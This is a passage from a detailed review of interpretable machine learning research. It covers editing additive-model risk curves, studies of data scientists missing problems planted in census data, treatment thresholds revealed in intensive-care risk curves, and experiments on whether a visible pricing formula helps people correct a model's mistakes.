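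Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and contain 100, 50 and 150 patients. The last two are in the wrong order, so both get their weighted average, $(50 \times 0.5 + 150 \times 0.3)/200 = 0.35$. The first bin doesn't change. When two bins are averaged, the one with more patients moves less.

The tool has several safeguards against careless edits. After each edit, it recalculates the model's accuracy on a sample of patients, and the user can view the result for everyone, for the patients in the edited stretch or for a subgroup such as women. Another panel shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. The tool also logs every edit, with room for a reason. The user can undo any edit and must confirm them all before saving the model.

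Two physicians on the research team tried it. One had trained a model on 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F. He suspected that doctors were giving these children something for the fever and waiting to see whether it worked, which delayed sepsis treatment beyond the period the model covered. He feared that the dip would make sick children look healthier than they were, so he levelled it. For breathing rate, he used the steady-rise edit to keep most of a plateau that a straight line would have removed. He thought the plateau was real because asthma and bronchiolitis often make children breathe faster without sepsis. The model also gave a high risk to blood pressures that were probably data errors, but he left this unchanged because he preferred false alarms to missed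 cases.

The team also edited the 2015 pneumonia model by setting the asthma term to zero and levelling the drop in risk after age 100. The age edit affected 28 of the 5,000 sampled patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The panel on affected patients showed that they were disproportionately women.

That tiny loss is almost no evidence of whether the edit was wise, because a curve can fit past records better and still be dangerous to use, as with the asthma term. Wang and colleagues accept this and say that an edited model needs testing in its intended use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance, but the paper has no results from patients.

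They also asked seven data scientists who already used additive models to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen implausible curves in their own work, and several already had ways of removing them. One curve in the loan model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, one because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third left it as it was, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

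Some of these edits had little to do with catching errors. Two participants said they had to remove strange patterns because the reasons that lenders must give rejected applicants would otherwise sound absurd. Such patterns can still be accurate. One participant worried that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they liked.

### Planted problems that data scientists missed

Nobody knew how many problems there were in the models the doctors reviewed, so the reviews can't show how many the doctors missed. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by planting six problems, which data scientists had described to them in interviews, in a public dataset from the 1994 United States census. People use the dataset to practise predicting who earned more than $50,000.

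They then observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as each explored the data and a model and answered questions. Six worked with an additive model and the plots from InterpretML, the package that includes the EBM. The other five worked with boosted trees and plots from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The two models were about equally accurate.

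| Problem | What participants faced | How many noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicates | Three different names for a federal employee | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two ways | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
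| Too few cases | A request to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

People did well only on the last two, where the question itself was almost enough to raise doubt. On the other four, they noticed the problem a quarter of the time (11 of 44 chances). The scoring was generous, since participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The researchers also asked directly about the feature that contained the problem.

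Everyone whose age had been replaced with 38 was a high earner, so the model learned that being exactly 38 raises the chance of a high income, and the age curve has a sharp spike there. People need no special knowledge to notice that this is odd. One participant saw the spike but accepted it, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

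A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience used the same data and tools. About half of them saw scrambled charts, in which the researchers had swapped feature names to make the least important features look the most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, and the difference was larger for the additive model than for SHAP. But they were no more likely to mention a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. One respondent with a scrambled SHAP chart wrote that it made sense for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job to have a high income. Only about a third of all respondents rated the model's readiness as neutral or low.

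Only 1.9% of the data scientists could accurately explain the scale on the plots that show one feature's effect, and nearly half misunderstood it completely. They read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's and found them less tiring. Those who read the plots well, or who had used machine learning for longer, were more reluctant to put the model to use. This is mildly encouraging, although the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had helped create InterpretML, so they had no obvious reason to want such a poor result for it.

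### Settling for a plausible story

The remark about the spike at 38 resembles the reasons the Münster doctors tended to make up for odd curves. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) think such explanations come from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention stop at the first answer that seems good enough. A clear plot quickly gives them such an answer.

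They tested this on 119 practitioners, again using the census data with two of the errors. Each of four groups had explanations from one tool, which was either plots of an additive model, SHAP plots, or one of two interactive dashboards. A comparison group had boosted trees and no ready-made explanations, though its members could write their own code or ask for hints. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions. One question showed how much each feature added to or subtracted from one person's score and asked what the model had predicted. The right answer was a high income, because the positive amounts outweighed the negative ones. One wrong answer was based on the large negative bar for the baseline, and another on the person never having married.

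| Group | Correct answers | Average time on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 20 minutes |
| Additive model plots | 44% | 4 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Dashboard for the additive model | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 5 minutes |

The comparison group got about three of five questions right, and the groups with explanations got about two. The groups with explanations also chose more of the answers that the researchers had written to sound plausible. Experience with machine learning didn't prevent this. People who did well tended to be less confident in their answers and more suspicious of the data.

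Kaur and colleagues' study does not establish that explanations do harm, because it mostly compared explanations people are given with explanations they have to ask for or produce. The comparison group used twice as many hints as the groups with simple plots, and at least one hint contained the plot that the others had received at the start. The result suggests that the effort of asking for or producing an explanation helps. The questions also tested whether people understood the model and the data, which is related to finding flaws but not the same.

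Readers can also go wrong by taking more from an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew nothing or almost nothing about machine learning. They used two simple models of disease risk and four accurate ways of explaining them:

- the model itself, as a formula or a tree
- a bar chart ranking the features by importance
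- a map of how the prediction changes with two features
- a sentence giving a change that would turn a high risk into a low one

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and another that it couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

With the map, 85% of people judged the first kind of statement correctly, compared with 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. But when the right answer was "cannot infer", no more than 39% of people chose it with any explanation, and people did worse with the map and the bar chart than with the sentence. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. The quiz format may explain some of this, since people may be reluctant to say that a question has no answer.

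One of the unsupported statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bar chart shows how much each feature matters but not in which direction, which seriously limits its use for finding flaws. In such a chart, the asthma term in the pneumonia model would appear as a bar, and a reader who knows that asthma is dangerous would probably assume that it raised the risk. InterpretML's overview of an additive model also ranks terms by size, so a reviewer has to look at the individual curves to see the direction.

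### Why the doctors found more

The doctors in Münster had several advantages over the data scientists, and the studies can't separate their effects.

Knowledge of the subject clearly mattered for the clotting test, but it can't fully explain the difference, because anyone can see that people don't become rich at 38 and poor again at 39. Time alone doesn't explain it either. The doctors spent only three minutes on each term, while the people in the 2020 survey spent an average of 44 minutes looking at a handful of plots and answering questions about them.

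The readers' task seems more important. The doctors had to check every term against a list of faults. The data scientists had questions such as how age relates to income, which they could answer correctly just by describing the spike. A study could easily test this by giving only half of the participants a list like the one used in Münster, but neither Kaur and colleagues nor the Münster team did so.

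Working as a group probably helped too. The three reviewers had to agree aloud on what a curve showed before they judged it. One knew the patients, and another knew the database. The data scientists worked alone on a dataset that most of them hardly knew. The doctors also had more reason to care, because they were reviewing a model of their own patients.

But the doctors' advantage may be smaller than it seems. In the census data, the researchers knew the right answers and could count the misses. In Münster, nobody knew how many of the 67 remaining curves were flawed, or how many of the 18 removed terms were sound. A team that is quick to reject odd curves will report many faults, whether or not they are real.

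Neither study had a control group that reviewed a black box without explanations. In Münster, such a group could have spent the same four hours with the boosted trees, the histograms and the same list of faults, and it might well have found the change in the clotting test. For the census data, a list of job categories would have revealed the three names for federal employees, which only one person in 11 noticed with the plots. The comparison group in the 2024 experiment comes closest to this kind of control, and it did better than the groups that had explanations from the start.

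## Risk curves that point to misguided treatment thresholds

The curves of an additive model can also help people look for errors in medical practice. An accurate model of patient deaths picks up the effects of treatment, as the pneumonia models did with asthma, so it may reveal which patients get too little treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched hospital records for signs of undertreatment. They suspected that doctors often start treatment at a convenient round number when a different cutoff would save more lives.

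### How a treatment rule marks the curve

They argue from biology that an untreated patient's risk should rise smoothly as a blood test result gets worse. But guidelines often set a fixed value for starting treatment, because a round number is easy to remember and apply. Two patients just on either side of that value are almost equally ill, yet only one gets the treatment. If the treatment works, the death rate should drop suddenly at that value. Someone who finds such a drop in a risk curve can therefore infer that there is a treatment rule, and may suspect that patients just short of the value would have benefited from treatment too.

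To put this more exactly, let $u(x)$ be the risk for an untreated patient whose test result is $x$, $v(x)$ the risk with treatment, and $p(x)$ the share of patients at that level who get it. Hospital records show only the mixture:

$$r(x) = [1-p(x)]\,u(x) + p(x)\,v(x).$$

In an invented example, a patient with test result $x$ has a risk of $4x$ percent if untreated and 10% if treated. Doctors should then start treating at a result of 2.5, where the two risks are equal, but their guideline has a cutoff of 3.5. The last column shows what happens if they follow the guideline only loosely, so that the share of treated patients rises steadily from none at 3 to all at 4.

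| Test result | Risk without treatment | Observed risk, strict rule | Observed risk, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 3.25 | 13% | 13% | 12.25% |
| 3.5 | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| 4.0 | 16% | 10% | 10% |

The strict rule produces a sudden drop in risk at 3.5, while the loose one produces a hump. A rule that starts treatment too early produces a sudden rise instead. If doctors treated everyone from 2 upwards, risk would jump from 8% to 10% at 2, because the treatment in this example has dangers of its own.

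Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases like these, covering four ways a treatment might help, each under strict and loose adherence to the rule. All the resulting distortions were jumps or changes of direction. The simulations confirm that treatment rules can produce such shapes, but not that a shape in real records came from a rule.

The premise about biology is plausible for most measurements. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, a systematic review, gives it some support because it found that many published cutoffs marked little more than the middle of the study's sample. Still, risk that rises steeply over a narrow range can be hard to distinguish from a jump.

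### Why boosted trees show jumps that splines hide

An EBM builds its curves from small decision trees, so a curve can change abruptly wherever the trees split a feature's range. Splines, an older way of fitting additive models, use smooth segments joined end to end, with a penalty for too much bending, so they have to spread a sudden change over neighbouring values.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on intensive care records. The EBM's risk curve dropped sharply at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff seldom take this measurement from healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The spline smoothed the drop away and underestimated the risk for patients with values between 300 and 600. The AUC was 0.834 for the EBM and 0.828 for the spline,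 so a reader comparing only accuracy would hardly have noticed a problem.

Lengerich and colleagues use EBMs for this reason, and they test each possible jump. They replace the curve $f$ near the jump with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which gives a curve $\tilde f$, and calculate how much better the original fits the patients' outcomes $Y$ given their features $X$:

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f).$$

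A large $T$ is evidence for a jump. They also look for places where a curve stops rising and starts to fall, but they ignore valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a test. They refit the model on 100 random resamples of the patients to see how stable the results are.

### Jumps without a treatment rule

Doctors' treatment decisions did not cause the drop at 332. The cause was easier to guess because 332 is not a round number, but a hospital that filled in missing data with a round "normal" value could create the same drop at a round number.

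Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, describe a related problem with the pneumonia patients whose recorded heart rate was 0. Their model lowers the risk score by 0.04 for these patients but raises it by 0.22 for anyone with a recorded rate in the normal range, where it has no data. That difference of 0.26 in log-odds would raise a 10% risk to 12.6%. They write that the best remedy would be to record the true heart rates. Since that is often impossible, they redraw the curve so that normal rates get about the same score as a 0.

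Tree-based models can learn abrupt changes in risk even where the true risk is smooth. In the intensive care data, Chang, Tan and colleagues, including Caruana, had found dips in risk near systolic blood pressures (the higher number in a reading) of 175, 200 and 225. They attributed these to doctors treating patients more aggressively from those values up. They then kept the patients' real measurements but generated artificial deaths from a smooth spline model with no thresholds. The tree-based models still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. This suggests that Caruana's rule of thumb, in his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects" is too confident.

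These features reappeared at the same values, which suggests that they depend partly on how the patients' readings are distributed. Staff may round the readings, or too few patients may have pressures that high. Resampling would reveal a jump that depends on a handful of deaths, but it might not reveal one caused by readings that cluster at the same values, because the trees would produce that jump in every resample.

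Splines miss real jumps, so they aren't a safe alternative. Chang, Tan and colleagues generated outcomes from five different kinds of model and scored each method by its worst result. The EBM did slightly better than the spline on average over six datasets, but the spline did better on these intensive care data. A careful reader could fit both and look more closely at any jump that appears only in the EBM.

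### Sodium and creatinine in intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues used pneumonia records from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at a single hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The newest version also let them check which treatments patients had received, and this check is their best evidence that treatment rules shaped the curves.

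Treatment and risk match most closely for sodium in the blood. The healthy range is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. Risk rises above that range, as doctors would expect, but starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. The pattern appears in all three versions of MIMIC. Staff also start giving much more water and electrolytes at about 150. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that severe cases get prompt treatment and mild cases get too little. A hospital that used the model to set priorities could make matters worse by diverting care from the patients with the most dangerous levels.

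Patients at different sodium levels may differ in other ways, though. Doctors sometimes deliberately raise sodium above the normal range to reduce brain swelling, and patients who need this are often gravely ill. These patients could add to the hump in the risk curve, unless the model's other features fully account for how ill they are.

The other main example is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Two widely used scores of illness severity have a cutoff at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre. In the newest records, risk is highest between 3 and 5 and falls sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, rises steeply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis and closer monitoring protect the patients with the worst results, and that more patients with lower levels might benefit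 from the same care. Changes in treatment match changes in risk less closely than they do for sodium, because risk peaks between 3 and 5, where it should fall if the extra dialysis saved many lives.

The paper shows the size of these changes on graphs and gives few numbers. The exceptions are chronic conditions in the pneumonia data, where the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease.

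One of the pneumonia examples fits the theory less well. Risk rises abruptly when systolic pressure falls below 80, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign that doctors follow a rule. But if doctors start a helpful treatment below 80, risk should drop there. A rise would fit a treatment that does harm at that point, or a cause unrelated to treatment.

In the oldest version of the intensive care data, risk jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps are smoother in later versions, which Lengerich and colleagues credit to better practice. But the newest version also has three times as many patients as the oldest, and jumps that arise by chance tend to shrink as data accumulate. The jump at age 80 appears in all three versions, so it is less likely to be due to chance. All three versions come from one hospital, however, and finding the same pattern at other hospitals would be stronger confirmation.

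### Are patients with high creatinine simply different?

Dialysis may not be the main reason that risk falls at high creatinine levels, because the fall also appears among patients who all get dialysis. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, studied 1,600 such patients in intensive care, leaving out anyone already on long-term dialysis. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 had died, compared with 21.9% of the rest. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and test results, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low-creatinine group. The researchers got consistent results for 694 patients from MIMIC, the database that Lengerich and colleagues used. *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury* similarly reports that patients who started continuous dialysis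 with creatinine above 3 had 44% lower odds of death.

There are several possible reasons. Muscles produce creatinine, so a frail patient can have a fairly low level even when the kidneys are failing. In *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients*, a study of 2,200 people on continuous dialysis, those with more muscle were less likely to die. Excess fluid in the body also dilutes creatinine and is itself a sign of severe illness. The patients below 4 were also sicker in other ways, with 54% on drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 31% of the others.

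This shows that patients with high creatinine can do better for reasons other than being the only ones to get dialysis. It doesn't refute the treatment explanation, because patients who start dialysis at a low creatinine level usually have some other urgent reason for it and so aren't typical of everyone at that level.

The top end of the curve may also include people on long-term dialysis, who often live with high creatinine for years and may enter intensive care for something unrelated to their kidneys. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review, cites one large comparison in which 20.8% of them died in intensive care, against 54.1% of patients who needed dialysis for a sudden kidney injury. Lengerich and colleagues don't mention excluding long-term dialysis patients. If these patients make up much of the top end of the curve, risk would fall there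 even if every patient in the unit got the right treatment.

### What stronger tests would add

Lengerich and colleagues concede that they used a simplified model of treatment decisions, that some jumps may reflect sparse data, and that only prospective studies could establish that a threshold causes deaths. They want their curves to help people refine existing scores, not replace them.

Researchers could go further with records that already exist by using a regression-discontinuity analysis. They would compare only patients just above and just below a cutoff, and check that the use of the treatment jumps there while age, other illnesses and the number of patients do not. Then they would divide one jump by the other:

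$$\text{effect of treatment} = \frac{\text{jump in death rate}}{\text{jump in share treated}}.$$

If the death rate falls by 1 percentage point where the share of treated patients rises by 25 points, treatment lowers the risk of death by 4 points for the patients who get it because of the rule. Lengerich and colleagues plot both death risk and treatment but don't do this calculation. The sodium cutoff looks like a good candidate for it.

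A sharp treatment threshold doesn't necessarily cause harm. Some intensive care units give potassium far more often once a patient's level drops below 3.5 or 4.0, and researchers who compared patients on either side of these cutoffs found no difference in outcomes. This method measures the effect of treatment only near the existing cutoff, so it can't show how patients far below it would fare if the cutoff were lowered.

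That requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to different rules. Dialysis trials have come close. Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues (2022) reanalysed one with 2,927 critically ill patients with severe kidney injury in *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy*. Doctors started dialysis within 12 hours for half of the patients and waited with the others until the injury persisted or a conventional reason for dialysis arose. Death rates at 90 days differed by 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −3.30 to 3.40), and patients in the early group probably had fewer days alive without dialysis.

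Two smaller trials disagree. *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* describes one with 231 patients at a single hospital, in which early dialysis saved lives, and another with 620 patients at several hospitals, in which it made no difference. None of the three trials compared creatinine cutoffs directly, so they don't rule out a benefit for some of the patients at the peak of the risk curve. But the largest trial gives little reason to expect that earlier dialysis would flatten that peak.

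## The apartment-price experiments: a visible formula and an overpriced flat

The doctors in Münster checked their model before anyone used it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) studied whether people notice a single wrong prediction while using a model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model, and some could see its formula. The researchers expected these people to be better at correcting a badly wrong prediction. In three of the experiments they were worse, at least when nobody had warned them that the flat was unusual.

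The researchers pre-registered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses publicly before collecting data. This matters because the main result contradicted what they expected.

### One model shown in four ways

The team took records of flats sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015 and fitted two linear models. The simpler one uses only the number of bathrooms $b$ and the floor area $s$ in square feet. In dollars, it predicts

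$$\text{price} = 350{,}000\,b + 1{,}000\,s - 260{,}000.$$

The other model keeps these three numbers and adds weights for six more features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The extra features hardly help, since both models explain 82% of the variation in prices.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 998 people to four groups. Each group saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its formula either visible or hidden. Another 252 people had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat. With one exception described below, the researchers chose flats for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so all four groups got almost exactly the same advice.

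Participants first practised on ten flats, learning the true price of each after giving their own estimate. Then they went through 12 new flats without feedback. For each one, people with a model did three things:

1. They looked at the flat's features and guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the model's prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

Let $m$ be the model's prediction, $u_m$ the person's guess at it, $u_a$ the person's own estimate and $a$ the true price. The researchers measured how well people could simulate the model by $|m-u_m|$, how far they departed from its prediction by $|m-u_a|$, and how wrong they were by $|a-u_a|$. On ordinary flats, people usually do well to stay close to the model's prediction because the model predicts better than they do. The last two flats were unusual and the model overpriced them, so the researchers counted a larger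 departure on these as a better correction. They put these flats last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### The flat with three bathrooms

The main test was the twelfth flat, which the researchers invented. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts

$$350{,}000 \times 3 + 1{,}000 \times 726 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000,$$

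which participants saw as $1.5 million. With a single bathroom, the same flat would come to $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, although in a flat this small they mostly take away living space. A reader of the formula can see the reason for the mistake: a bathroom adds the same amount whatever the size of the flat.

An invented flat has no true price, so nobody can say exactly how far off the prediction is. But the study's tables include four real one-bedroom flats of 750 to 925 square feet, which sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million. The cheapest had two bathrooms and was the eleventh flat in the test. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. It was also the only flat for which the models' rounded predictions differed.

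Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they could easily see from their own formula that the models would value additional bathrooms too highly, and they designed the invented flat to exploit this. So the formula did help people find a systematic error, but those people had built the model and were looking for a case it would get wrong.

### What participants did with the formula

The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary flats in the first experiment, in thousands of dollars.

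| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Departure from the model's prediction | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, formula visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, formula hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | n/a | n/a | 331 |

As expected, people who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001, so a difference this large would arise less than once in 1,000 experiments if the presentation had no effect). People who saw the long formula did worse than those who saw no formula. Working through either formula would have given the right answer to within rounding, so many people evidently didn't do the arithmetic.

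Understanding the model better did not make people follow it more closely. A planned comparison of the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one showed no significant difference (p = 0.5). Those models differ in both the number of features and the visibility of the formula, but the paper's appendix separates the two factors. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula strayed slightly further from the model on ordinary flats (p = 0.016), but in the third they stayed slightly closer (p = 0.041). Seeing the formula seems to have no consistent effect.

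Having a model helped participants estimate the prices of ordinary flats, however the model was presented. But the model's average error on these flats was only about $170,000, so participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

On the flat with three bathrooms, the two groups who saw a formula gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for the two groups who didn't. People who saw the formula therefore stayed about $125,000 closer to the inflated prediction, and their departures from it were significantly smaller (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The effect is modest, since by the figures in the appendix, the visibility of the formula accounts for about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the prediction. All four averages were higher than the price of any of the four similar flats, so even the groups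 who didn't see the formula corrected only part of the error.

The results for the two-bathroom flat are harder to interpret. Departures from the model's prediction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.379). But this flat had a true price, and the estimates of people who saw a formula were significantly further from it (p < 0.001). If every estimate had fallen between the true price and the model's prediction, a larger error would have meant a departure smaller by the same amount, so some estimates must have fallen outside that range. The measure of departure also ignores direction, so raising an inflated price even further counts as correcting it. People without a model came closest to the true price, which suggests that the prediction pulled the other groups' estimates upwards.

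For the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten, in case Americans from elsewhere found New York prices too unfamiliar to judge. This time they predicted that people who could see the formula would correct its mistakes less. They recruited 750 new people and got much the same results. The groups who saw a formula valued the three-bathroom flat at $146,000 and $136,000 on average, compared with $132,000 and $122,000 for the others (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

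### Estimating the price before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they heard about any model. Then they went through the flats again, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. The researchers wanted to measure how far the advice moved people, using the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

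Here $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ is the final one. The result is 0 for someone who ignores the model, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to its prediction and 1 for someone who adopts it.

The planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one again showed no significant difference in how much weight people gave the model. But the average weight was 0.64 in both groups that could see the formula and 0.55 and 0.60 in the two that couldn't, and visibility had a significant effect in the appendix's analysis of all four groups (p = 0.001). So people may have given the model slightly more weight when they could see how it worked. A fifth group, who believed the predictions came from a human expert, behaved much like people with the hidden model.

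The disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared on the unusual flats. People who saw the formula and people who didn't showed no significant difference in how far they departed from the prediction, for either the two-bathroom flat (p = 0.337) or the three-bathroom flat (p = 0.847).

In a 2018 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues made the stronger claim about this result that people with a visible formula were better able to correct the model than in the first two experiments. The 2021 paper claims only that the gap between visible and hidden formulas did not appear. This is safer because the experiments differed in their participants, the amount of practice and other respects.

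One of the researchers' two ideas about why the gap disappeared was information overload. A screen full of numbers may have distracted people from the flat itself, whereas people who had to price the flat first had already looked at its features.

The other idea was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price themselves. People who understood the short formula would correctly guess that the model would predict a high price for the three-bathroom flat. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and saw that lower number while estimating the price. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate of the price instead.

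### A note that the flat is unusual

The fourth experiment removed the anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature model, with 800 new participants. Half saw the formula. Independently of that, half saw a red note above each unusual flat saying it had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asking them to take this into account.

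People saw two unusual flats, with an ordinary one between them. One of the unusual flats was the three-bathroom flat described earlier. The other also had one bedroom and three bathrooms but measured only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.1 million. The table gives people's average estimates in millions of dollars.

| Group | 726 square feet (model: 1.5) | 350 square feet (model: 1.1) |
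|---|---|---|
| Formula visible, no note | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Formula hidden, no note | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Formula visible, note | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Formula hidden, note | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the note, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, by about $110,000 on each flat (both p < 0.001). They hadn't guessed the model's prediction beforehand, so anchoring on such a guess can't fully explain the earlier results. The note lowered estimates whether the formula was visible or hidden, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant for the larger flat (p = 0.996) or the smaller one (p = 0.101).

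Showing that the note reduced the gap requires directly comparing the gaps with and without it. It isn't enough that the difference was significant without the note and non-significant with it. A rough calculation from the published averages and tests suggests that the note did reduce the gap for the larger flat, from $110,000 to zero. For the smaller flat, the gap fell only to about $50,000, and chance could easily explain that change.

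### Is information overload the reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the most likely cause is overload, in the sense that the display draws attention away from the flat rather than that people can't hold enough numbers in their heads. Besides the effect of the note, they point to the people who saw the eight-feature formula, who had the most to read. In the first two experiments, they were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them on ordinary flats and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data. The loss of accuracy was also small. In the first experiment, the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups with a model was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

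If overload kept people from correcting mistakes, a long formula should do more harm than a short one. But the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on corrections, so they used only the short formula in the fourth experiment. That formula consists of three numbers, which may still distract people but are unlikely to overwhelm them.

Another possible explanation is that people mistook the formula for a fact about the market. Those who saw the two-feature model read in their instructions, "Each bathroom is worth $350,000." Someone who doesn't know what a bathroom adds to the price of a Manhattan flat might believe this, and then find $1.5 million reasonable for a three-bathroom flat. People who couldn't see the formula would have to rely on their own sense of what such a flat is worth.

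A small trial run before the third experiment gives this idea some support. For each flat, participants estimated the price and then saw the model and its prediction. People who could see the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, even before seeing its prediction for that flat. The researchers suspected that these people had learned the weights from earlier flats and were applying them to new ones, so they changed the design to prevent this.

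This explanation fits the other results about as well as overload does. In the third experiment, people had already priced every flat before they learned what the model adds for a bathroom. In the fourth, the note gave them a reason to doubt that the usual amount applied. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give one group an equally crowded screen with no information about the value of a bathroom. If overload is the cause, that group should also fail to correct the price.

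The researchers didn't track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so they couldn't tell who had noticed the three bathrooms. A low estimate doesn't prove that someone noticed them, because people's estimates differed from the model's by about $150,000 even on ordinary flats.

### How far the result reaches

The participants were online workers in the United States with no special knowledge of property. They received a fixed payment of $1.00 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for an accurate estimate and had little reason to check a formula carefully. An estate agent who loses money on a bad valuation might use the same formula differently. For instance, when staff at a fashion company decided how to allocate stock, they overruled a readable rule more often than an opaque one.

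The finding also rests on very few cases. The first, second and fourth experiments each had two unusual flats, and in the first two experiments the measure of departure showed a clear effect on only one of the flats. For every unusual flat, the prediction was too high because of the value the model gave to extra bathrooms. The experiments therefore don't show whether a visible formula would also make people miss a price that was too low, or an error caused by a wrongly recorded floor area.

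The order of the flats may have mattered too. In the first two experiments, people saw 20 ordinary flats before the first unusual one, so they had time to get used to the model and to get tired. That may be realistic for someone whose job is to check a mostly reliable system. But everyone saw the flats in this order, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been more alert to an unusual flat near the start.

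A GAM might produce different results. It would show the user a curve for bathrooms instead of a single weight, and the curve might level off after the second bathroom, which would reduce the error. But without pair terms, the model would still add the same amount for a third bathroom in a tiny flat as in a large one. A term combining bathrooms and floor area could account for the difference, if the data included enough small flats with several bathrooms. It would also give the user more to read, which should make mistakes harder to catch if people miss them because of information overload.

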